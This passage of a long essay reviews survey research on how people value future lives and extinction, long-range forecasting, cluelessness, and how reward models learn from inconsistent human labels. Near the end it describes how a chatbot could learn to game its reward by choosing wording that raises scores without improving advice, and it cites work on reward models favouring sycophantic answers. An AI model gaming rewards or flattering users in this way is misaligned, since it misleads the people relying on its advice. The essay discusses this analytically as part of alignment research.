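In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 5,095 Americans, separately varying the uncertainty about saving future lives and how many generations away those lives were. People valued future lives less as either increased. Greater uncertainty made people more willing to save fewer lives now instead of more lives later, particularly when the later lives were further away. Uncertainty therefore explains part of the discounting in these surveys, but generational distance has its own effect.

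### Distance in time and social distance

That effect may have little to do with time, because people in later generations are also less closely connected to us. Greene (2024) argues in *Social bias, not time bias* that people favour those who are socially close to them and have no bias about time as such when they think about future generations.

The argument is that impatience seems to be a dislike of waiting, and nobody waits after they are dead. Someone offered one cookie now or two in ten hours feels drawn to the single cookie, but the delay would bother them much less if they were about to spend those ten hours unconscious. Greene also cites experiments in which people's preference for having good things soon shrank or disappeared when they were choosing for someone else. The evidence on this is still limited. *Intertemporal empathy decline* reports that it is not well known whether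 present bias extends to other people's well-being, but gives reasons to suspect that it does.

The next thought experiment is about Cleopatra, who might want an extra dessert even if it will cause a death many centuries later. She might not care much about a commoner in 2022, but it is hard to believe she would care more about a commoner in 1522. She might, however, give up the dessert to save a future queen in either century. A discount function based on social distance can represent this pattern, but one based on dates can't. Psychologists already measure social discounting by asking people to imagine ranking the 100 people closest to them and to choose, for example, between $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given rank. The value people give to the other person's reward falls along a hyperbola as the rank gets more distant.

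Social distance could also explain why discount rates fall with delay. Our grandchildren's grandchildren are already strangers to us, and people born a few centuries after them can't be much more socially distant. This affects the choice between Seal and Store. If the weight of a life falls to 1/45 after a century and then stays there, the 500 expected deaths under Store count as 11 deaths today, slightly more than the 10 lives that the extra money for Seal could save in hospitals. If the weight continues to fall at 3.8 per cent a year until the year 3000, one life now equals roughly 30 quadrillion lives then, and the deaths hardly count.

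Family ties somewhat influence people's answers, but not always in the same direction. American parents with children at home discounted lives 25 or more years away more heavily than other people did, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while the children were still young. In Britain, people who had never been parents were more likely than past parents to choose the health policy that favoured their own generation. In *Discounting Beyond Death*, a small online study, the 138 participants distributed welfare differently among their own descendants than among future generations in general.

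Greene's account fits the British non-parents less well. If people simply favour those who are close to them, people without children should mostly have favoured their own generation. Yet when the health question offered no equal split, 73 per cent of them did not choose the policy that favoured their own generation. Some may have been thinking of nieces or of children they still hoped to have, but a sense of duty to later generations seems at least as likely an explanation. The American results on generational distance don't settle the matter, because people further away in time usually also feel less close.

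Even if closeness fully explains why people count future lives for less, whether an AI should learn to do the same is an open question. Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that partiality between generations can justify caring more about people who are nearer in time. But that partiality depends on when the judge lives. A reward model trained on today's judgments would learn how much people in the 2020s care about deaths in the year 3000, and people in 2500 would have reason to weigh those deaths quite differently.

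### Is there a value underneath?

The results so far allow two readings. The first is that most people have no fixed weight for future lives and construct one from the cues in the question. This fits the gap between the results of the telephone surveys and those of the equity format. It also fits a smaller effect in the American national survey, where people who were asked about lives before money had discount rates for lives about 20 per cent lower than people asked about money first.

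Cropper and colleagues defend their data by noting that support for the present programme rose steadily as its share of the lives increased, and was higher at longer delays, even though different households answered different versions. This shows that people weren't answering at random, but not that they already held a view, because someone can make up a starting point on the spot and still adjust it sensibly when the numbers change.

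The other reading is that most people are close to impartial, but some question formats hide this because the answers also reflect doubts about the programme, hopes for technology and hints from the interviewer. The reasons people gave and the formats in which discounting disappeared partly support this reading. But it doesn't easily explain why some people would never trade present lives for future ones, or why generational distance has a separate effect. It's probably true of many people, but the evidence doesn't establish that it's true of most, because the clearest cases of apparent impartiality come from questions that favour equal shares or the young.

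The surveys mainly gave different questions to different groups. A decisive test would ask the same people about future lives in several formats, in random order, and again some months later. If people have no fixed value for future lives, someone who discounts them heavily in one format will often not do so in another, and answers will drift between sessions. If people are nearly impartial underneath, their answers in every format should converge on equal weights once the questions specify that both programmes are equally likely to succeed, that technology won't save the future lives anyway, and that everyone involved is a stranger of the same age. People who see their own conflicting answers should also tend to keep the impartial one. Cropper and colleagues reinterviewed some of their Washington respondents to see how stable the answers were, but left the results to an appendix available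 on request.

Testing Greene's claim requires questions that separate the effect of time from the effect of closeness. A researcher could ask respondents to weigh a stranger abroad today against their own descendant in 200 years, or strangers in 200 years against strangers in 900 years who seem equally close. If only closeness matters, respondents should give the two groups of strangers the same weight.

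## Do surveys about extinction and distant generations give stable answers?

A programme that saves lives in 100 years is short-term by the standards of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. Many longtermists worry most about human extinction, because it would prevent all future lives. To say how bad extinction would be, people have to put a value on a future with no end date.

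The philosopher Derek Parfit posed the best-known question of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone would dispute that each is worse than the one before. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and 99 per cent or between 99 and 100 per cent. He thought the second difference was greater, since a few survivors could rebuild civilization, but he predicted that most people would choose the first.

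### Parfit's question in five versions

In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published a test of this prediction with 2,507 participants in three samples. They also asked simpler questions. *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes* (Warren, 2019) reports that almost 80 per cent of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad, and that they strongly agreed we have a moral obligation to prevent it.

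The researchers then gave 1,251 members of the British public a modified version of Parfit's comparison between three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. They lowered the middle toll from 99 to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem likely. About 90 per cent of people ranked the outcomes in the expected order, and only they were asked which difference was bigger, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Each person saw one of five versions. *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* (Schubert, 2018) gives the percentages who chose the second difference, and who therefore found extinction "uniquely bad".

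| Version | What it changed | Second gap bigger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 23% |
| Zebras | The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% |
| Sterilization | People can't have children, but nobody dies | 47% |
| Reminder | A note says that humanity could have a long future unless it goes extinct | 50% |
| Very good future | Humanity enjoys a very long utopia unless it goes extinct | 77% |

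The same team got similar results in the United States, but independent replications seem to be lacking.

The second gap is bigger only if extinction is more than twice as bad as the catastrophe that kills 80 per cent. Suppose a government can remove either a 1 per cent chance of extinction or a 2 per cent chance of the smaller catastrophe. If people weigh outcomes by their probability, those who find the second gap bigger should prefer removing the risk of extinction, and those who find the first gap bigger should prefer removing the other risk. The plain version therefore suggests that most of the public would choose to remove the risk of the smaller catastrophe, and the utopian version suggests the opposite. People agree that extinction is the worst outcome and that we should prevent it, but their answers about how much worse it is than near-extinction depend heavily on the wording.

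### New facts and new emphasis

Some of the changes in the table are reasonable. The zebra and sterilization versions describe different events, which the researchers chose because they expected people to feel less for the individual victims. Someone can care more about dying people than about dying zebras without contradicting themselves.

The utopian version adds facts about the future, and a person with fixed values could answer it differently for that reason. Let D be the badness of everyone alive today dying, F the badness of losing the whole future after them, and r the chance that humanity recovers after losing 80 per cent of its people. The smaller catastrophe then has a badness of 0.8D + (1 − r)F, and extinction has a badness of D + F. The second gap is bigger when

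0.2D + rF > 0.8D + (1 − r)F, or (2r − 1)F > 0.6D

Someone who thinks recovery is at most 50% likely should always choose the first gap, however much they value the future. Someone certain of recovery should choose the second gap if F is more than 0.6 of D. In the utopian version, recovery is certain and F is enormous. In an earlier survey by the same team, people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, so many of those who chose the first gap in the plain version may have cared about the future but expected little good from it.

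The effect of the reminder is harder to justify. Schubert says the reminder only pointed out things that people could have worked out for themselves, yet it more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which makes it a framing effect. But some people may have assumed that losing 80 per cent of the population would end humanity, and for them the mention of recovery was new information. This could account for part of the 27-point rise. The utopian version changed the emphasis as well as the facts, because it stressed that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

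Schubert's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* concludes that the public's views on the badness of extinction may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people haven't thought much about it. The researchers did find stable answers among people focused on reducing existential risk, whom they recruited partly through a newsletter for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Nearly all of this group chose the second gap in both the plain and the utopian versions. If developers kept only judges whose answers stay the same when a question is reworded, they would get more consistent labels, but they would also select judges who already hold a particular view.

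### How far ahead concern reaches

Researchers have also tried to measure how many generations people care about. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, defined a generation as 25 years, which puts the year 3000 about 39 generations away. Their American participants gave very different horizons depending on the question:

- When people said how many generations we should have in mind in collective decisions, the average was about ten. The standard deviation was roughly twice that, so a few very large answers must have raised the average. The question also opened by saying that most people feel obliged to protect the world for future generations.
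- When people divided 100 points of moral concern between the present and the next 100 generations, they gave more than half to the present. Concern was close to zero after about 50 generations.
- When people could give each generation up to 3 points without taking any from the others, the average for most participants fell below 1 at the eighth generation. Law and colleagues call this near-zero concern, although the average was still 0.92.

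People living near the casks in the year 3000 fall well outside the first question's time horizon but within the second's.

About a fifth of participants showed much less decline. Law and colleagues identified them with a questionnaire of seven statements about our duty and ability to help future generations. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 for generations living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now, and counted as impartial if they averaged at least 75 for every date. In *The case for longtermism*, Syropoulos, Law and Young used a similar scale and classed roughly 25 per cent of participants as longtermists.

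These percentages depend on the cut-off. Someone who scores 70 for every date is impartial but misses it, while someone whose scores fall from 100 to 76 meets it. In one survey that used the seven statements, 63 per cent of people called themselves longtermists after reading a short description of the view, but only 23 per cent met the cut-off.

The questionnaire's layout also affects the answers. Its developers first showed 903 people one date at a time, with a seven-point scale. People who saw 100 years first rated it 6.10 on average, and people who saw 10,000 years first rated that date 6.05, so distance made almost no difference. But the people who started with 100 years later rated 10,000 years only 5.52. The developers decided that the high first ratings were a bias, and they now show all the dates together. This helps people compare the dates, but it may also hint that they should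 rate them differently.

The scale is very reliable in one respect, since people who agree with one statement nearly always agree with the others. But participants answered only once in each of the eight studies used to develop it, so we don't know whether they would give the same answers a few months later. There is better evidence that the answers predict behaviour. In one of those studies, people could do pages of tedious number-spotting to earn money for a charity that protects future generations. Those classed as impartial completed 3.25 pages on average, compared with 2.08 for everyone else. Still, concern for future generations explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in effort. Syropoulos and colleagues found that longtermists worried more about climate change and were more likely to support policies against it, but climate change already harms people alive today.

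*Longtermism summary* describes a small pilot by the research organization Rethink Priorities that separated two reasons for neglecting the distant future. One scale measured "presentism", the belief that people alive now matter more than people who may live later, and another measured doubt that we can improve the distant future. People who scored high on presentism tended to agree with an argument for putting today's needs first, but doubt about our influence was only weakly related to agreement. Both scales helped predict which kinds of government spending people preferred. Developers could use similar scales to find out which reason lies behind a judge's vote for Store.

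### Guessing what others think

Americans underestimate how much other Americans care about future generations. In 2024, psychologists from the same group as Law and Syropoulos asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults whether they supported 20 policies and institutions for protecting future generations, and asked a second sample to estimate other people's support. Many people in both main parties supported these measures, but people greatly underestimated how many. When the researchers corrected these estimates, people's own support rose. The 20 measures were among the most popular in a longer list, so guesses had more room to be too low than too high.

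This is a problem for training if judges answer as they think most people would, either out of modesty or because their instructions ask what users want. A majority of judges could privately prefer Seal and still choose Store because each thinks the public cares only about cost. Hiring more judges would not help, because they would all make the same error.

### A billion people or ten billion

Extinction might prevent a billion future lives or a trillion, but people's answers often change little with the number of lives at stake, even for people alive today. *Scope Insensitivity* cites a study of chlorinated drinking water in which the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, while the amount people were willing to pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If the value people put on future lives scaled the same way, a trillion lives would count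 about four and a half times as much as a billion. This is only an illustration, since limited budgets also hold down what people will pay.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 789 Americans which of two civilizations they would rather bring into existence. Both would last for millions of years, with no overcrowding or shortages, but one would always have ten times as many people as the other. Some participants read that everyone was happy, and others that everyone was unhappy. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilization) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

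| People alive at any one time | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

People preferred the larger happy civilization when the populations were small, but at a billion they slightly preferred the smaller one. Several mentioned overcrowding in their comments, even though the researchers had ruled it out and excluded anyone who rejected that assumption. As in the telephone surveys, some people seem not to have accepted the stated facts.

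In another experiment, people compared a civilization of 1,000 people with the highest possible happiness, 100, with a larger civilization whose people had a happiness of 50. Raising the larger population from 100,000 to a billion hardly affected the answers. Among people following their first instinct, the average moved from 2.71 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, which still favoured the civilization of 1,000. That would make sense for someone who cares only about average happiness, but the answers about happy and unhappy civilizations show that most people also care about totals. Many may not have multiplied the number of people by their happiness. In a related experiment, only 47 per cent recognized that 4,000 people with a happiness of 60 have the same total as 6,000 people with a happiness of 40. The largest population in these experiments was 10 billion, and there is little reason to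 expect people to cope better with a trillion.

### Creating happy people

How bad extinction is also depends on whether it is good to create happy people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Most people seem to disagree. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. Participants rated the change on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy person, so the two effects were about equally strong. The researchers found the same balance for an empty world and a world of 10 billion people.

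People gave suffering more weight in their answers to other questions. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness felt like torture, they said about 75 per cent of a world's population must be happy for its existence to be better than nothing. When both feelings were mild and equally intense, they said 62 per cent. In a pilot for the same project, 172 people considered pressing a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer. The median person would press it only if the world also contained 1,000 happy people. People consistently think adding happy lives is good and adding unhappy lives is bad, but the number of happy people they required to make up for one unhappy person was about one, two, three or a hundred, depending on the question.

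Reinstein, who summarized two expert reviews of this work for the evaluation service The Unjournal, reports a possible explanation from one reviewer, Stijn Bruers. The researchers asked what it would take for a world to be positive overall, and people may want a clear majority of happy people before they call a world positive, or of unhappy people before they call it negative. If so, asking what would make a world negative might produce an answer of about 75 per cent unhappy people, and the extra weight on suffering would disappear. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

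The other reviewer doubted that the answers measure values at all, because nobody has any experience of choosing between populations. When one experiment let participants say that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, fewer than 2 per cent did. But some participants may still have answered without having a real opinion. Rethink Priorities tried to measure whether people think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, but had little success because people found the questions very hard to understand.

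Some of the odd answers may arise because people care about something other than happiness. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues) found that people prefer a small population that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. The researchers suggest that people value the continuation of humanity in itself. Someone with this value could think extinction terrible but care little whether the future contains a billion people or a trillion. Their survey answers would look insensitive to numbers even though their preferences were coherent.

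## Can anyone predict the outcomes being judged?

A judge with settled values can still choose the wrong policy because of a bad forecast. Chloe gave distant deaths a tenth of full weight and estimated a 5 per cent chance that people will abandon the casks, so she picked Store. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the expected deaths count as 50 even at her weight, as they did for Anna, and she should have picked Seal. A reward model trained on her label would still learn to favour Store.

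Her label doesn't show whether the forecast or the weight was at fault. Asking for the forecast separately would help, but people's values can also affect their forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes "fact-value conflation", in which people shade a forecast to avoid the mistake they would find more distasteful. A judge horrified by the thought of leaking casks might believe the chance of a leak is 5 per cent but say it is 20. Researchers discourage this by scoring forecasts against what happens, which they can do only once the outcome is known.

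### Forecasts that have come due

Few old forecasts are suitable for scoring. As Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains, many were too vague, and others depend on data that nobody collects any more.

Tetlock and colleagues had an unusually good set of forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last 25-year forecasts reached their deadline in 2022. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per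 cent scores 0.25. The table gives average scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always give the average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always say "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Specialists did clearly better than generalists on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72 per cent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with 52 per cent from generalists. They also gave lower chances than generalists to the countries that didn't. Expertise made no difference to predictions about borders. One explanation the researchers consider is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable principles for predicting when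 a region will break away.

This is evidence of skill at 25 years, but under easy conditions. There were only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years, and three countries supplied all the positive cases. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly. They projected the scores further ahead and estimated that soon after year 50, border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50 per cent, while nuclear forecasts would still beat that rule at 100 years. That rule is easy to beat when events are rare, since always saying "no change" scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons without any knowledge of the countries.

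The forecasts of nuclear war show how much a track record can depend on one event. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent, and the other forecasters put it at 18 per cent. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had been used in the first ten years. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the 100 years to 2097, 40 and 42 per cent, but nobody can score those until the period ends.

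Forecasts about the casks depend on even smaller risks. If the risk is the same every year, Anna's 50 per cent over 1,000 years means a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,400, and Ben's 5 per cent means about 1 in 19,500. Suppose that 100 sites have each stored waste for 50 years and nobody has abandoned any of them. We would expect three or four abandonments at Anna's rate and probably none at Ben's, so the record is evidence for Ben's forecast if sites fail independently. But a war or the collapse of a state could lead people to abandon all the sites at once, and we can learn little from 50 peaceful years about how often that happens.

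### The 2022 extinction tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI or pandemics, and 80 superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes superforecasters as people with a record of accuracy over short periods.

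In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss their reasons, but neither group changed the other's views much. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome.

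By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average chance of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

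The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected faster change in general, which would explain both results, so their accuracy on AI may not carry over to extinction. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended current trends, although taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

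The institute also checked whether the people who had been most accurate so far agreed about extinction. They didn't, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Developers therefore can't yet use short-run scores to decide whether to train on the 6 per cent estimate or the 1 per cent estimate. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030.

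### Rewarding agreement

Reciprocal scoring is a method for questions whose answers nobody can check. Organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to match them is to research it carefully too.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, asking 1,284 people ten questions about things like oil prices and the weather less than four weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for being close to the outcome, a second for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which also counted how people judged the range of possible outcomes, the group scored against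 outcomes did slightly better. In another study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19, and they largely agreed on which would work best.

The method's obvious weakness is that forecasters can win the prize without doing any research. Karger and colleagues give the example of a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all the forecasters answer zero, they match each other perfectly and win. The researchers' solution is to include people known to work hard in good faith, so that the others expect careful answers from them.

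Careful forecasters can still share a mistake. In the researchers' model, each person's research gives the true value plus a random error. If everyone's research also contains the same bias, then

forecast = true value + shared bias + individual error

Averaging many forecasts removes most of the individual error but none of the bias that forecasters share. Reciprocal scoring doesn't detect this bias either, because the score depends on the gap between one person's forecast and other people's, and a shared bias cancels out of that gap. For example, if the true chance of abandonment is 50 per cent but forecasters from stable countries all think 5 per cent is realistic, they will answer about 5 per cent and score well. Reciprocal scoring can therefore show that skilled people reach the same answer after careful work, but not that the answer is true.

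The choice of group also matters. Superforecasters predicting other superforecasters would score well by putting the risk of extinction near 1 per cent, while experts predicting other experts would score well by saying 6 per cent. We can't learn from the month-long test which group to use for outcomes centuries away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the gains from such methods may be limited to the next one to five years.

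### The cluelessness argument

Even a perfect forecast of whether people will abandon the casks would leave out most of what follows from choosing Seal or Store. The philosopher James Lenman (2000) argued that we are almost entirely ignorant of the consequences of our actions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

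1. Actions that affect which people are born usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many important actions affect who is born, and a great many trivial actions help to cause others that do.
3. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, we can therefore hardly ever tell whether an act is right.

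Lenman adds that we can plainly tell that Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust, and concludes that consequentialism is false. But the third step is a problem for anyone, consequentialist or not, who asks judges to compare whole futures.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) defends the early steps with the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them conceive a child that day, and the delay will almost certainly change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the help. We can't assume that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be around 100 units above or below zero.

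Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless when we have to decide. Helping the old lady might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and we have no reason to think either story more likely. The two possibilities therefore cancel in the expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, even though the actual effects won't. Lenman objects that this relies on giving equal probabilities to things we know nothing about, which leads to contradictions. If we don't know a book's colour, for instance, we could give "red" a probability of a half (red or not red) or a tenth (one of ten colours). Greaves replies that these contradictions show only that the rule needs limits, and that the two stories about the old lady are exactly symmetrical.

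"Complex cluelessness" is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have reasons to expect better long-run effects from one act, different reasons to expect better effects from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is giving away bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Store could raise a similar problem, because it leaves plutonium where later people could use it for energy or for weapons. These possibilities aren't symmetric, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

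Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a range of probabilities. Suppose Chloe considers any chance of abandonment from 5 to 50 per cent reasonable. Given the weight she uses, the deaths count as anything from 5 to 50, so some of her probabilities favour Store and others favour Seal. Under the most permissive rule Greaves discusses, she may choose either. A form that makes her pick one would record a preference she doesn't have.

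Philosophers disagree about the extent of the problem. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the effects of each act. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

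### Effects that last

The main reply is that some effects persist, so we can influence the far future without predicting it in detail. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, look for actions that make the world more or less likely to enter an "attractor state", a condition that tends to last a very long time once the world is in it. Extinction is the clearest case. As *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism* points out, the world could enter some of these states fairly soon, so forecasters can concentrate on the next few decades.

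This makes the task much easier for extinction, because no one needs to forecast how long it will last. But forecasters still have to estimate the risk of extinction this century, and the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of six on that. They also have to estimate how much a policy would change the risk, and judge whether the future that extinction would prevent is likely to be good.

Whether an institution will last is itself uncertain. An institution with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance is under 1 per cent. Both institutions would probably survive their first century, so observing them for that long might not show which has the higher risk of ending.

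Seal's effects are more predictable because they depend mainly on rock. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) analyses cluelessness using David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation. A causal link is insensitive if it would still hold under somewhat different circumstances. A well-built repository should hold its waste under many different governments, although later people might drill into it. Safe storage in casks depends on every generation looking after them.

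Persistence doesn't remove complex cluelessness either, since a policy that lowers the risk of extinction will have other lasting effects too. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed are in tension with the importance of such indirect effects combined with a permissive rule like the one that would let Chloe choose either policy.

### How good a forecast has to be

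A vague forecast can be good enough if every reasonable version of it leads to the same choice. In the simplified example, which counts only deaths from the casks and lives saved in hospitals, someone who gives future deaths full weight should pick Seal whenever the chance of abandonment is above 1 per cent. They don't need to know whether Anna's 50 per cent or Ben's 5 per cent is right. For someone who gives those deaths a tenth of the weight, the threshold is 10 per cent, which lies between the two forecasts. That person's label therefore depends on a prediction that nobody can make well.

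Judgments that depend mainly on physical processes are the most likely to pass this test. We know how fast plutonium decays, and geologists can study how water moves through rock, so a judge can compare burial sites using well-founded forecasts. Judgments about avoiding irreversible disasters in the next few decades can sometimes pass. If a measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its present level, it would save an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today on the superforecasters' estimate, and 4.8 million on the experts'. Both groups should support the measure if its downsides are as bad as losing 100,000 lives, but they could disagree if they are as bad as losing 2 million. However, a judge must also forecast how much the measure would reduce the risk, which may be harder than forecasting the risk itself.

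Judgments that depend on politics or institutions over many centuries will usually fail, unless the choice stays the same across a very wide range of forecasts. Simulated outcomes and agreement among forecasters cannot supply the missing evidence. The failure of prediction is also a reason to leave options open. Developers could still ask judges how bad a specified outcome would be, such as 1,000 deaths in the year 3000, and keep the answers separate from estimates of its likelihood. They would need to check that judges accepted the stated facts, since many people in the surveys about saving lives did not.

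## What does a model learn from inconsistent answers?

People's answers about future lives and extinction change with the question's wording and format, and sometimes from day to day. As with forecasts, developers could cancel out most of the random errors by collecting many thousands of answers, but this wouldn't remove errors that push everyone the same way.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose every judge prefers Seal to Store but marks the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. Seal will then win 80 per cent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that best fits these labels is the log-odds:

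gap = ln(share choosing Seal / share choosing Store)

Here the gap settles at ln(0.8/0.2), or +1.39. With 100 labels the estimate will typically be off by about 0.25, and with 10,000 labels by about 0.025. If the judges made mistakes 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, the gap would settle at +0.41. Random error weakens the learned preference, but with enough data its sign will be right.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might change what judges reward. If the effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act like extra noise and average out. If they push in one direction for a long time, collecting more labels will not remove them. The paper has no new data on whether stress has these effects, but the reasoning applies to any lasting influence on judges. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*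 (2026) similarly concludes that when judges favour answers that agree with the user, the direction of their bias determines the direction in which training moves the chatbot.

### One question in two wordings

The wording of a question is one such influence. Suppose 80 per cent of judges choose Seal when they read "a 5 per cent chance that people abandon the casks", but only 30 per cent do when they read "a 95 per cent chance that the casks stay guarded". The developers pool all the answers and leave the wording out of the reward model's input. The table shows what the model learns.

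| Share of forms that say "abandon" | Judges choosing Seal | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |

A positive gap favours Seal, and a negative one favours Store. The judges and the facts are the same in every row, so the sign of the learned value depends on the mix of forms the question writers chose. It changes when the share of "abandon" forms falls below 40 per cent. More data will make the developers surer of the estimate, but the estimate will still depend on their choice of questions. With an even mix, it will typically differ from the true value for that mix by 0.06 after 1,000 labels and by 0.006 after 100,000.

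These percentages are invented, and real effects are often smaller. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of routes in a simple driving game and varied only the question. One group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes made people slightly more likely to count only the points scored along the route shown. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect. Each group had only nine people, but changing the question affected how well the learned reward performed. These people had learned the scoring rules and could see the routes. People judging the year 3000 have neither advantage, so wording may affect their answers more, as it did in the extinction surveys.

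If developers included the wording in the reward model's input, the model could learn a gap of +1.39 for one wording and −0.85 for the other, but someone would still have to decide which to use. When the chatbot writes the descriptions itself, as it does in memos to a minister, training could also teach it to write "abandon" whenever it recommends Seal, because that raises the score without improving the advice. Reward models already rely too much on such superficial features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated several of them and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of evaluations.

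### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the wording of the question or the judge's identity or mood. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on answers affected by hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning a comparison against another option. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs chosen at random.

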